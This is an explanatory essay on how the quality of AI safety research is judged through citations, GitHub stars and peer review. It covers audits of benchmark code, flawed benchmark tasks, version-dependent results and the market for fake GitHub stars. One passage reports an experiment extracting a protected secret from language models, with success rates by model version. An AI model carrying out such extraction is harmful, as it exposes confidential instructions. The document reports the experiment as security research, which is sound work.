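# How the quality of AI safety research is signaled, and where the signals fail

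## What counts as a sign of good safety research, and who relies on it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. It produces papers, code, datasets and test results. Funders choose which work to fund, employers choose which researchers to hire, and researchers choose what to read and build on. Almost none of them can check every piece of work themselves, so they rely on signals, which are easily observed facts used to judge quality that is hard to check directly. One such signal is the number of times other papers cite a paper.

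### Why readers do not simply check the work

Checking research takes expert time, even when the question is as narrow as whether the code runs. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules used to compare AI models or methods. Only 27 had public code. Two doctoral researchers spent a total of more than 220 hours on the testing, or about eight hours per code repository. This established whether the example scripts ran, but not whether the papers' conclusions were right, which is harder to check. Chu and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure scientific quality at scale.

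Few readers would spend eight hours. When the same team surveyed 42 researchers with experience in language-model safety, 32 said they typically spend under two hours deciding whether a repository is usable, and nobody reported more than six. The survey is small, but people with less of a stake in the code, such as grant evaluators, are unlikely to spend longer.

Experts can't always read papers quickly either. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) specialize in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and chaired a workshop on it. In *An analysis of AI-generated content*, they report that they often read the same abstract three times without understanding its claims. Submissions to the workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The chairs suspect that part of the growth comes from AI tools that make manuscripts easy to produce,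 though they did not try to measure how much.

### How large the literature is

Chu and colleagues estimate that over 250,000 papers on language models appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. If 50,000 papers all had code, and running it took eight hours per paper, one person would need about 200 working years to run it all.

That total depends heavily on what "safety" means. It comes from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and Chu and colleagues do not list the search terms behind it. Their own study treats three topics as safety topics: jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards; prompt injection, which slips hostile instructions into the text a model reads; and hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that look correct. Their Semantic Scholar search for hallucination papers returned about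 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the word only as background. If the 50,000 came from a similar search, many of those papers are not strictly safety research.

A much narrower count appeared in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers post. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. Only the class for work on frontier AI and misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) counts as safety. Papers on truthfulness and reliability, or on ethics and fairness, are classed separately, so most hallucination papers are not counted. By this definition, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of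 11,979, without NeurIPS). The sharpest jump was from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024.

This count has the opposite fault because it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. Only 9 of its 2,328 safety papers concern AI control, the attempt to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, so someone who looked only at conference papers would conclude that almost no one works on the topic.

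*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, gives a third figure of about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. It uses a trained classifier and a deliberately broad definition that includes security and related concerns. The three shares are compatible because each has a different denominator: papers on language models for Chu and colleagues, accepted conference papers for the LessWrong post, and all AI research for ETO. Even under the strictest definition, one person could not keep up with the research. Spending eight hours on each of the 999 conference papers from 2026 would take four years of work, and those papers are only part of that year's output.

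Growth has also made it harder to rely on knowing the researchers, an older substitute for checking their work. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The method misses perhaps a tenth of these links, which is too few to explain the drop. Most safety papers at these conferences now come from people outside the established safety organizations, and a funder who has never heard of them has to rely on other signals.

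### The signals people use instead

A GitHub star is a bookmark or sign of approval that a user gives to a code repository on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Citations are references to a paper in later papers. Since older papers have had longer to collect them, some researchers prefer citation density, a paper's average number of citations per day since its release. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models or methods by benchmark score or user votes. A paper aggregator is a site or list that collects, ranks or summarizes papers, often automatically. Papers near the top get readers they might not otherwise reach. On LessWrong and similar forums, readers vote posts up or down and the site displays the total. In peer review, the oldest of these signals, a journal or conference asks other researchers to read a submission, then accepts or rejects it largely on their advice. The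 conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept 20–30% of submissions.

Organizations display citation counts where visitors will see them. MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, shows a count beside each paper. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is about how to test methods meant to stop a model from being misused or misdirected. Its page on the MATS site showed 29 citations for it and 0 for two works from March 2026, quite possibly just because they were new. ETO also compares countries by citations. In the tables of its *AI safety* page, safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations if they have an American author and 35.5 if they have a Chinese author.

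Unlike the other signals, peer review requires an expert to read the work before judging it, but it is also under strain. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee ran their workshop's reviews through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Almost every review from 2024 read as human-written, but in 2026 Pangram flagged the entire text of 17% of reviews. In a sample of 24 papers that Pangram rated as heavily AI-generated and that had both human and AI reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, and because Pangram assesses only style, a flagged review may still contain a person's honest opinion. The review process also still sorted papers. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while the rejected papers were the most heavily flagged. Reviewers may have been recognizing good research, or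 they may just have disliked the prose.

### Four things a signal might track

People use "quality" to mean several things, and research can have one without the others. A signal might track how many people have noticed the work, whether its claims are true, or how useful it is to other researchers, who may want the code or the dataset whatever they think of the argument. For work on defenses, a signal might also track whether the method, in real use, stops people who are trying to get past it.

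A paper that presents a new filter for harmful requests can get a mention from a well-known laboratory and a thousand stars on its repository. Other teams may adopt the code because it is easy to run. The reported numbers can be accurate for the requests tested, yet the filter may still fail the first time someone who knows how it works tries to get past it. Conversely, a careful negative result can be entirely correct and go almost unread.

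Stars come closest to measuring attention. Citations reflect both attention and usefulness, and researchers also cite papers to criticize them. A leaderboard can report a score accurately, but it doesn't show whether the score matters. Peer reviewers try to judge correctness, but they mostly work from the text, and Chu and colleagues point out that the review process does not assess the quality of the accompanying code. None of these signals directly measures how well a defense works in real use, which is what a company installing one needs to know.

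### How much a weak signal is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how far a signal can carry a judgment. Measure both signal and quality in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that the two are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and quality rises in a straight line with the signal, plus random scatter. Let r be the correlation between them. Then

quality = r × signal + √(1 − r²) × noise,

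where the noise is a standard normal variable unrelated to the signal. The noise averages zero, so for an item whose signal is z standard deviations above average,

expected quality = r × z.

With hypothetical values of r = 0.3 and z = 2, an item beats about 98% of its rivals on the signal, but its expected quality is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, or about the 73rd percentile. Quality varies around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95, which is nearly as much as it varies among all items. The item therefore has roughly a 26% chance of being below average, and about a 67% chance of being better than an item with an average signal. If r were 0.7, its expected quality would be 1.4 standard deviations above average, and its chance of being below average would fall to about 2.5%.

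A correlation of 0.3 is still useful for some purposes. A funder who picks 25 projects this way can expect the group to be clearly better than average, because the errors largely cancel if they are independent. A company that relies on a single defense can't average out its errors.

Popular work tends to score well on every signal, so a second signal adds less information than an independent one would. Suppose two signals each correlate at 0.3 with quality, and a paper scores two standard deviations above average on both. If the signals are uncorrelated, the paper's expected quality is 1.2 standard deviations above average. If they correlate with each other at 0.5, it is 0.8, not much better than the 0.6 expected from one signal alone.

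A few items collect most stars and citations, so the counts do not follow a bell curve and the formula is only a guide to the size of the problem. Researchers often reduce the effect of this skew by comparing ranks. The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the jointly normal case, it is close to r (0.29 when r is 0.3).

### What happens once people rely on a signal

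The calculation treats r as fixed, but two laws from the 1970s give reasons to expect r to fall once people start relying on the signal.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a school program in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and the children got worse teaching. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's questions is doing much the same thing.

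Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy, and it can apply even when nobody cheats. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart thought it broke down largely because banks were now free to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls noticing a similar pattern in most developed countries: the relationship almost always failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this into a law in a "jocular footnote" in 1975: when a government relies on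 a statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the auditing of British universities, including their research.

"Collapse" is too strong a word for many cases, because a signal can lose half its value and still be better than chance. The remedy also depends on how the signal became less correlated with quality.

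When a signal of research quality is wrong, the cause is often unintended random error. A good paper may have few citations because it came out last month, or a submission may get an inattentive reviewer. More observations will usually reduce the error.

Selective reporting is harder to deal with. Every published number is true, but the authors published only the favorable ones, such as the best of several scores or the tests that a defense passed. More numbers chosen in the same way do not help, because readers need to know what else the authors tried.

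Fraud means that the signal itself is false, as when someone buys stars or invents data. It does the most damage among the highest-ranked items, which are the ones people look at. Among 1,000 repositories, for example, about 23 would have star counts more than two standard deviations above average without fraud. If the owners of 10 others buy enough stars to pass that threshold, those 10 make up 1% of all the repositories but 30% of the ones above it.

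## Stars, citations and working code: an audit of 31 safety benchmarks

Testing how well a signal tracks quality requires measuring quality separately, a laborious step that signals let people skip. Chu and colleagues did this for safety benchmarks in 2026, using the state of each paper's code as their measure of quality. This measure is narrow, but other researchers can use a benchmark only if they can run it, so broken code defeats much of the purpose of publishing one.

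### How the audit worked

The team searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination released between November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and November 1, 2024. They found 39 candidates, then excluded surveys, papers on unrelated subjects and papers that only used someone else's benchmark. That left 31 papers: 13 on hallucination, 12 on jailbreaks and 6 on prompt injection. Of these, 27 had a public code repository, which the team found through Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code. For comparison, they used 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce benchmarks, 168 of which had public repositories.

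The audit measured adoption in five ways: total citations, citations per day, total GitHub stars, stars per day, and the number of scientific fields in which citing papers appeared. It excluded self-citations.

The team used two standard tools, Pylint and Radon, to score how well the code followed Python conventions and how complicated it was. They also recorded how often the authors updated each repository and how quickly they answered users' questions. Then two doctoral researchers tried to run the code in every repository by hand, on a server with four high-end graphics processors. They followed the authors' instructions, ran the example scripts and fixed what they could. If a repository still did not work after four hours of setup and debugging, they marked it as not runnable. When the two testers got different results, the team kept the better one.

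These rules favor the benchmarks. The testers knew the field, had good hardware and kept trying longer than most users would, so an ordinary user would probably see more failures. The test was also easy to pass, since an example script only had to run.

### How much of the code ran

The testers got the code for 21 of the 31 papers to run, 12 without changes and 9 after repairs. Three more papers had code that the testers could not get to run, three had repositories holding only data or other materials, and four had no public repository. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Chu and colleagues report.

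| Result | Papers | Share of 31 papers | Share of 27 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example scripts ran, with or without repairs | 21 | 68% | 78% |
| Example scripts ran without changes | 12 | 39% | 44% |
| Guide to the data | 19 | 61% | 70% |
| Flawless installation guide | 5 | 16% | 19% |
| Ethical guidance in the repository | 2 | 6% | 7% |

The audit's abstract gives 39% as the share of repositories that are ready to use, but this appears to be the share of papers. Code ran unmodified for 5 of 13 hallucination papers, 4 of 12 jailbreak papers and 3 of 6 prompt-injection papers, which makes 12 of 31, or 39%. Those 12 are 44% of the 27 repositories and half of the 24 that contain any code.

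A benchmark paper picked at random from this group has a 39% chance of having code that works straight away. The chance rises to 50% if the code has already been found.

The most common faults were mismatched software library versions and scripts pointing to file locations that did not exist. For the repositories that eventually ran, getting from a fresh copy to a finished example took about two hours on average. Most of the researchers in the team's survey would give up before then, so many of them would abandon code that works.

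The installation guides account for part of the delay. Five were flawless, four worked but left out version numbers, 14 had faults, and one repository had no useful guide. Ethical guidance was even rarer. One widely cited jailbreak repository held hundreds of harmful responses from successful jailbreaks in plain text with no warning, although its paper discussed the ethics.

Although these results look bad, benchmark authors did at least release code for 87% of their papers, compared with 44% for the comparison papers.

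### What stars and citations went along with

Among the benchmark papers, GitHub stars per day and citations per day had a Spearman correlation of 0.47. Papers that gained stars faster tended to gain citations faster, but there were many exceptions. Because the sample is small, the approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.7.

A paper's citations were more closely related to its authors' standing. Chu and colleagues took the highest h-index among each paper's authors (an h-index of 20 means that 20 of a researcher's papers have at least 20 citations each). They found a correlation of 0.71 with citation density, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 0.85. They do not call this favoritism, because the audit cannot show whether well-known researchers attract readers because of their names or write better papers.

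In this sample, neither kind of popularity had a statistically significant correlation with coding standards or maintenance, and neither did the authors' prominence.

It could not show very much, though. Comparing five measures of adoption with eight measures of code makes 40 pairs, and testing 40 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms by chance. The team therefore applied a correction that demands stronger evidence from each pair. If the correction covered all 40, the strongest correlation had to reach a p-value of

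0.05 / 40 = 0.00125.

With 27 repositories, a correlation must be at least about 0.6 to be statistically significant after the correction. If the true correlation between citations and code quality were a weak but useful 0.3, a study of this size would detect it about one time in 25 with the correction and about one time in three without it. So a strong link between popularity and coding standards is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

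Averages can also mislead here, because a few hits pull them up. The comparison papers averaged 47.8 citations and the benchmark papers 30.6, yet a test based on ranks found no significant difference between the groups. With stars the two methods point in opposite directions: the comparison repositories averaged about 55 more stars, but benchmark repositories tended to rank higher. A funder who looks only at the average would think that benchmarks do worse on GitHub, when the typical benchmark does better. (Either figure may include stars that someone bought.)

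### Does working code earn citations?

Whether the code ran was the only feature of the code associated with citations. Papers with runnable code had a significantly higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004), as did papers whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005).

In both comparisons, the papers that did worse had no code to run, so the results don't show whether researchers reward working code over broken code. Only three papers had code that the testers could not get to run, too few for Chu and colleagues to draw any conclusion about them.

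The nine papers whose code needed repairs don't show whether only ready-to-use code brings more citations. Their citation density did not differ significantly from that of papers without code or that of papers with ready-to-use code. With groups of nine, twelve and at most seven papers, these comparisons could easily miss a real difference.

Several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Releasing any code may bring citations, since papers with code and data available had higher average citations, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.058). Well-known groups may both release code and get cited for other reasons. Popularity may also improve the code, because a popular benchmark has more users to report faults and its authors have more reason to fix them, and the testers saw the repositories only after any such fixes.

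A benchmark with many citations is somewhat more likely to have code, but users still have to try the code to find out whether it works.

### Code that runs and tasks that are wrong

A good coding score does not make a benchmark scientifically valid. Pylint awards up to 10 points for following programming conventions and avoiding common mistakes. The benchmark repositories averaged 5.9 and the comparison repositories 5.2. A benchmark could score 10 while marking right answers wrong, and hard-to-read code can still compute the right number. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind do not fully capture scientific quality.

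Checking validity means reading the test questions and the marking rules. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI system do this for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, read each task's instructions, the environment the model would work in and the grading method. It marked a flaw as major if the flaw made the task unsolvable. For example, the instructions might ask for a sorted list without specifying the order, while the grader accepts only one order.

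The auditor found major flaws in 42.2% of safety tasks (1,646 of 3,900, from 22 benchmarks), the highest rate of the nine fields. The rate was 25.7% overall and 13.2% in mathematics. About half of the issues in safety tasks concerned the grading. A mathematics problem usually has one numerical answer, but a safety task often needs another language model to judge whether a response was acceptable, and that judgment can be wrong.

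When people checked 56 of the major flaws the AI auditor had reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Those flaws came from 12 frontier benchmarks, so the auditor's accuracy on safety tasks may differ. Even if only 73% of the flagged safety tasks really had major flaws, that would still be about 31% of all the safety tasks. The auditor also missed between a sixth and almost two-fifths of known problems in three benchmarks outside safety, so the true share of safety tasks with major flaws could be higher than the share it flagged.

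Wang and colleagues chose their benchmarks from recent model releases and from papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, so many had passed peer review, and most are probably newer than those in the Chu audit. A faulty marking rule is harder to notice than a repository that won't start, because the script still finishes and prints a score without warning.

### One failure, two repairs

When code fails to start, users' fixes can also make its scores doubtful. Chu and colleagues came across a good example in their own testing.

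Many safety benchmarks send questions to OpenAI's models through the company's software library. Version 1.0.0 of that library changed the command for requesting a response, which broke code that used the old one. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used the library, and 6 of those had problems with it. Four used the old command without specifying a library version, so a new user would normally install one in which the command no longer worked. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run all of their code.

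The two testers ran into these failures separately and fixed them differently. One followed OpenAI's migration guide and rewrote the commands. The other left the benchmark's commands mostly unchanged and either added code to translate them or modified the library's internal code. The testers could also have installed an old version of the library for the four repositories that used only old commands. Both got the code working, but they changed the evaluation in ways that a reader of their results would not see.

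Suppose one research team reports that attacks on its defense succeed 12% of the time on a benchmark whose code needed repairs, and another team later reports 9% for a rival defense. The second defense may be better, or the teams may have repaired the benchmark differently, changing how requests reached the model or which settings applied. Readers can't tell which unless both teams published their modified code. Testing both defenses with the same repaired code would avoid most of this problem.

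The practical size of the effect is unclear. Chu and colleagues do not report a difference in scores between the two repairs. They cite user reports that different versions of the library gave noticeably different responses to the same prompt, even with the same random seed, but these reports are weak evidence.

There is better evidence for a related problem, failing to record the exact version of the *model*. Companies often update a model without changing its name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security and found that 73.6% did not give enough detail to identify the model they had used. None of those papers discussed the omission.

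Evertz and colleagues then measured how much results could change with the model version. They gave several versions of OpenAI's models a secret to keep and tried 1,000 times per version to extract it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that extracted the secret, was 4.6% for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for another. In a second experiment, they rebuilt a hate-speech detector whose original paper had said only that it used GPT-4, without giving the version. One version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%.

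Even with perfect records, some comparisons would be unsound, because benchmarks can use the same name for different measurements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks along with their scoring rules. Under headings such as attack success rate, some counted every success, some counted repeated uses of one strategy only once, and some graded how harmful the response was. Two scores of 10% may therefore mean very different things. Solanke didn't count how often this happens across the catalogue, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

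### What other audits found

The Chu audit covers three topics and stops in November 2024, so it leaves out the benchmarks of the last two years, including the newer tests of AI agents. The authors found no significant improvement in code quality during the period they studied.

Audits of neighboring fields give some idea of whether safety is unusual. The largest, which Daniel Olszewski and colleagues published in 2023 after more than eight person-years of work, covered 744 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) restates its main results. Of the 744 papers, 298 came with code or other research materials. Olszewski's team got 46% of those to run, and only 20% of the repositories they tested produced the results in the paper, which is at most about 60 of the original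 744 papers.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) covers more recent work that uses language models to find and confirm security flaws in software. Of 104 papers, 59 had publicly accessible materials. Chen tried 18 of these under rules fixed in advance. Ten completed the workflow described in their papers, and repairing the software environment allowed only one more to do so.

Before any repairs, the two audits had similar results, with code running in 10 of 18 cases for Chen and 12 of 24 for Chu and colleagues. After repairs, Chu's testers got 21 of the 24 repositories that contained code to run, a much better result than Chen's, but under looser rules. Chen counted only repairs to the environment, while Chu's testers could also edit the code, and the better of two attempts counted. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a researcher in either field should expect about half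 of the available code to work as supplied, and a good deal more to work after a few hours of repairs that can include changing the code.

Reproduction is harder when a study depends on a commercial model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) covers 69 studies, of which only five had materials fit for a reproduction attempt. Two of the five were partly reproduced, and none fully. The causes included missing scripts and incompatible library versions, as in the Chu audit. Some code also failed because outside services had withdrawn the access points it relied on, which users cannot fix.

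Old code therefore tends to decay unless someone maintains it. In Solanke's catalogue, 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks (70%) had stale GitHub repositories. A stale repository may still run, particularly if it is mostly data, so the share of broken ones is presumably lower.

### Why the code stays poor, and what would help

Chu and colleagues blame peer review and citation counts, which reward new ideas rather than usable code. The burden often falls on junior researchers, who spend days debugging other people's benchmarks and have little say over what gets rewarded. Even authors who want to maintain their code struggle to, because grants are short, people move on to other projects, and the libraries it depends on keep changing.

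This is plausible, though the audit did not test it, and the survey supports it only partly. Of the 42 researchers surveyed, 20 said that better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, while 14 said it makes no difference. If the 20 act on what they say, better code should bring some extra citations, and the audit may have been too small to detect them. However, 36 of the 42 asked only for code that runs after some debugging, so authors who publish code in that condition are roughly meeting the community's expectations.

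To change the incentives, many leading security conferences now offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers examine a paper's code and award badges if it is available, runs, or reproduces the paper's results. Heye and colleagues report that taking part is optional and that the volunteers struggle to keep up with submissions. They also cite a study of 1,487 sets of research materials from software-engineering venues between 2017 and 2022, which found no significant improvement in overall quality. That study doesn't isolate the effect of badges, but it gives little reason to expect quality to improve on its own.

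The checklist that Chu and colleagues offer benchmark authors is mostly cheap:

- Specify the exact version of every important library, above all those that connect to language models.
- Include a small example that runs in a reasonable time with those versions.
- Give the Python version and step-by-step installation instructions, and avoid file paths that exist only on one machine.
- Explain the format of the data, and provide a sample.
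- Put warnings about harmful content in the repository as well as in the paper.
- Rerun the code from time to time, and consider distributing it in a container, a package that includes the software it needs.

The first item alone would have prevented four of the six failures with the OpenAI library. The two repositories that mixed old and new commands needed someone to run the code on a fresh machine before release, which the small example would have encouraged. Only one repository in the audit offered a container. Neither containers nor fixed versions help once a company retires the model or service that the code calls, so the last item requires continuing work that someone has to fund. Chu and colleagues worry that public criticism of code will fall hardest on small teams with no engineers to spare.

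AI agents may make checking easier. Heye and colleagues gave one the papers and code from the Olszewski audit, and it set up 28% of the materials that people had managed to run. That figure depends on the model, and stronger agents should do better. *ReproRepo* (2026) tests whether agents can find problems just by reading a repository. It uses 7,553 problems that users reported with the code of 1,149 machine-learning papers. The best setup, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a user's report in about 90% of the papers, although agents often failed to locate the exact fault. Nearly all of these repositories had a known problem. A funder who wanted to screen grant applications this way would also need to know how often the agent reports problems in code that works, which *ReproRepo* was not designed to measure.

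## Bought stars on GitHub

Star counts measure attention only if the stars come from people who noticed the work, and anyone can buy stars for as little as ten cents each. The largest study of this trade, *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024), covers July 2019 to December 2024. It appeared in 2026 at ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference.

### How the market works

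Sellers offer stars on their own websites, in messaging apps and on shopping sites such as Taobao, usually in batches of 50 or 100. In July 2024, He and colleagues listed seven sellers they found through Google. The cheapest charged $0.10 per star, with a minimum order of 100 and delivery within a week. The most expensive charged $1.62 per star and took up to a month.

Some users trade stars instead of buying them, through exchange sites or chat groups whose members star each other's repositories. Companies have also offered gifts for stars, as the database maker OceanBase did in 2021. Its chief technology officer later apologized. Traded and rewarded stars often come from real people, but He and colleagues count them as fake because they don't show that anyone liked, used or bookmarked the code. GitHub's rules forbid buying, trading and rewarding stars.

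Founders buy stars because venture capitalists treat them as a sign that a product has a future. Job seekers use them to make their GitHub profiles look better, and criminals use them to make malware look trustworthy. In a 2018 survey by Borges and Valente, which *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026) cites, three in four developers said they consider the star count before using or contributing to a project. Stars can also help a repository reach GitHub's Trending page, and some lists of research papers rank papers by how fast their code gains stars.

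Research repositories often have few stars, so a small purchase can change how popular a repository looks. In the audit by Chu and colleagues, the average gap between the safety benchmarks and the comparison repositories was 55 stars, and a $10 order would more than close it.

### How the detector works

Hao He and colleagues built a program called StarScout to search GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that held 326 million stars for the period studied. The program can't detect payments, so it looks for patterns in the accounts that give stars. A seller has to either create throwaway accounts or use the same accounts for many customers, and both leave a pattern.

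An account fits the low-activity pattern if its entire record is one star and at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. A real person who signs up, stars a project and never returns also fits this pattern. StarScout therefore ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, since sellers often set a minimum order of 50.

The lockstep pattern is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. Formally, the program looks for a group of at least *n* accounts and at least *m* repositories, such that each repository gets stars from at least *ρn* of the accounts within a period of length *Δt*. The team set *n* = 50, *m* = 10, *ρ* = 0.5 and *Δt* = 30 days. Each of the ten or more repositories must therefore receive at least

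0.5 × 50 = 25 stars

from the group within some 30-day period. The period can differ from one repository to the next, and so can the 25 accounts.

StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used to find fake likes, because checking every possible group would take too long. The algorithm starts from one repository and adjusts the period to find the largest group it can, so it may miss some groups.

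The two patterns together produced 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories, about 4.9 million of them from the lockstep pattern. But many owners of those repositories had probably done nothing wrong. He and colleagues found that very popular projects often have a small number of fake stars, probably because sellers' accounts star famous projects to look normal. The team therefore says that a repository had a fake-star campaign only if it meets all of these conditions:

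- In at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars.
- In that same month, more than half of its new stars were suspected fakes.
- Suspected fakes make up more than 10% of all the stars it has ever received.

This left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The six million in the study's title is the count before this filter.

Suppose a repository with a filter for harmful requests has 600 stars. It gained 130 of them in May, and StarScout flagged 90 of those as suspected fakes. The repository counts as having had a campaign because the flagged stars number more than 50 and make up 69% of the month's stars and 15% of the total. If it had 1,200 stars in total, it would not count, because the same 90 would be only 7.5% of them. It also would not count if a popular newsletter had brought in another 100 real stars in May, because the suspected fakes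 would then be 39% of that month's stars. The rule can therefore miss purchases by projects that are also getting real attention.

### How far to trust the flags

To find out how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a set of accounts that security researchers had already caught promoting malware. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its 15,672 accounts.

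False accusations are harder to measure, because nobody outside the trade knows which stars were bought. The team instead checked how many flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of those with campaigns had, compared with 5% of randomly chosen repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. Without the campaign rule, only 14% of the repositories found through the low-activity pattern had disappeared.

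This is good evidence that most flagged repositories were up to something. It still leaves room for a fair number of mistakes. Suppose that every guilty repository disappeared and that innocent ones disappeared at the usual 5% rate. If *x* is the innocent share, then

0.05*x* + (1 − *x*) = 0.90,

which makes *x* about 10%, or roughly 1,900 repositories. The true number may be much lower, since some guilty repositories surely survived. He and colleagues point out that even a detector that was right 99% of the time would falsely accuse about 180 repositories.

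Those mistakes are probably mostly among the 1,783 flagged repositories that were still online, the group that includes the research projects. If all 180 mistakes were in that group, about one in ten of its repositories would be wrongly flagged. Both checks mainly show that StarScout catches malware, and are much weaker evidence that it is right about a paper's code. A lecturer who told 60 students to open accounts and look at a course repository could produce the low-activity pattern without paying anyone.

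He and colleagues name individual repositories only when these are obviously malicious, and they say that StarScout's evidence is not enough to justify punishing anyone. Justifying punishment would usually require private data, such as the internet addresses behind the accounts, which GitHub has but the researchers don't.

### What the flagged repositories were

Fake-star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak, in July 2024, 3,499 of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had campaigns, or 16.66%. Fake stars were still only about 1% of all stars, because most stars go to projects that never had a campaign. Fakes were therefore far more common among small projects that suddenly became popular than across GitHub as a whole.

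About 84% of the repositories promoted by these campaigns were active for less than ten days. The names of those since deleted often contain words like "crack", "bot" and "cheat", and He et al. infer that most of the deleted repositories were malware posing as pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats.

For the repositories still online, they read the descriptions of all those that had reached GitHub Trending, all those linked to published software packages, and a random sample of 299 others. The five most common categories were:

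| Category | On Trending (78) | Linked to packages (229) | Sample of the rest (299) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or phishing | 20.5% | 9.6% | 31.1% |
| AI and language models | 32.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Blockchain | 12.8% | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| Tools and applications | 19.2% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Tutorials and demos | 5.1% | 2.6% | 20.4% |

AI and language-model projects were the largest non-malicious group overall and the largest group of any kind on Trending. Many were repositories for academic papers and many others were start-up products, but the study doesn't include a count of either. Scaling up the random sample gives very roughly 270 AI repositories that had suspected campaigns and were still online.

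The study names no AI safety repository and has no separate category for safety, so it does not measure manipulation in safety research. It also doesn't report how many AI repositories had no campaign, so nobody can use it to work out what share of AI projects, let alone safety projects, buy stars. The later measurements don't show these shares either. The study does establish that stars are cheap, that people appear to have bought them for academic AI code, and that someone reading a star count would not have noticed.

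### Whether bought stars bring real ones

Buyers often hope that fake popularity will attract real users. To test this, He and colleagues fitted a regression to 12,738 monthly observations of repositories with campaigns. It predicts how many real stars a repository gains in a month from the real and fake stars it gained earlier. With the star counts on a logarithmic scale, the version that best handles lasting differences between repositories is

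real stars this month = 0.364 × real stars last month + 0.148 × real stars two months ago + 0.097 × all earlier real stars + 0.074 × fake stars last month + 0.029 × fake stars two months ago − 0.045 × all earlier fake stars,

plus one term for each repository and one for each month. Because of the logarithms, the numbers work as percentages: 1% more fake stars last month goes with about 0.07% more real stars this month.

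Doubling last month's fake stars goes with about 5% more real stars this month, while doubling last month's real stars goes with about 29% more. After two months the sign changes, and doubling the older fake stars goes with about 3% fewer real ones. For a project that would otherwise gain 40 real stars a month, these effects come to about two extra stars in the first month, one in the second, and then one fewer in each later month. (This leaves out the small knock-on effect of the extra real stars.)

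Hao He and colleagues warn that the regression may not show cause and effect. For instance, an inexperienced owner might both buy stars and run the project badly. The short-term gain is doubtful for other reasons too. Owners may buy stars around a launch, when real attention is already high and about to fade. StarScout also misses some fake stars, which the regression counts as real.

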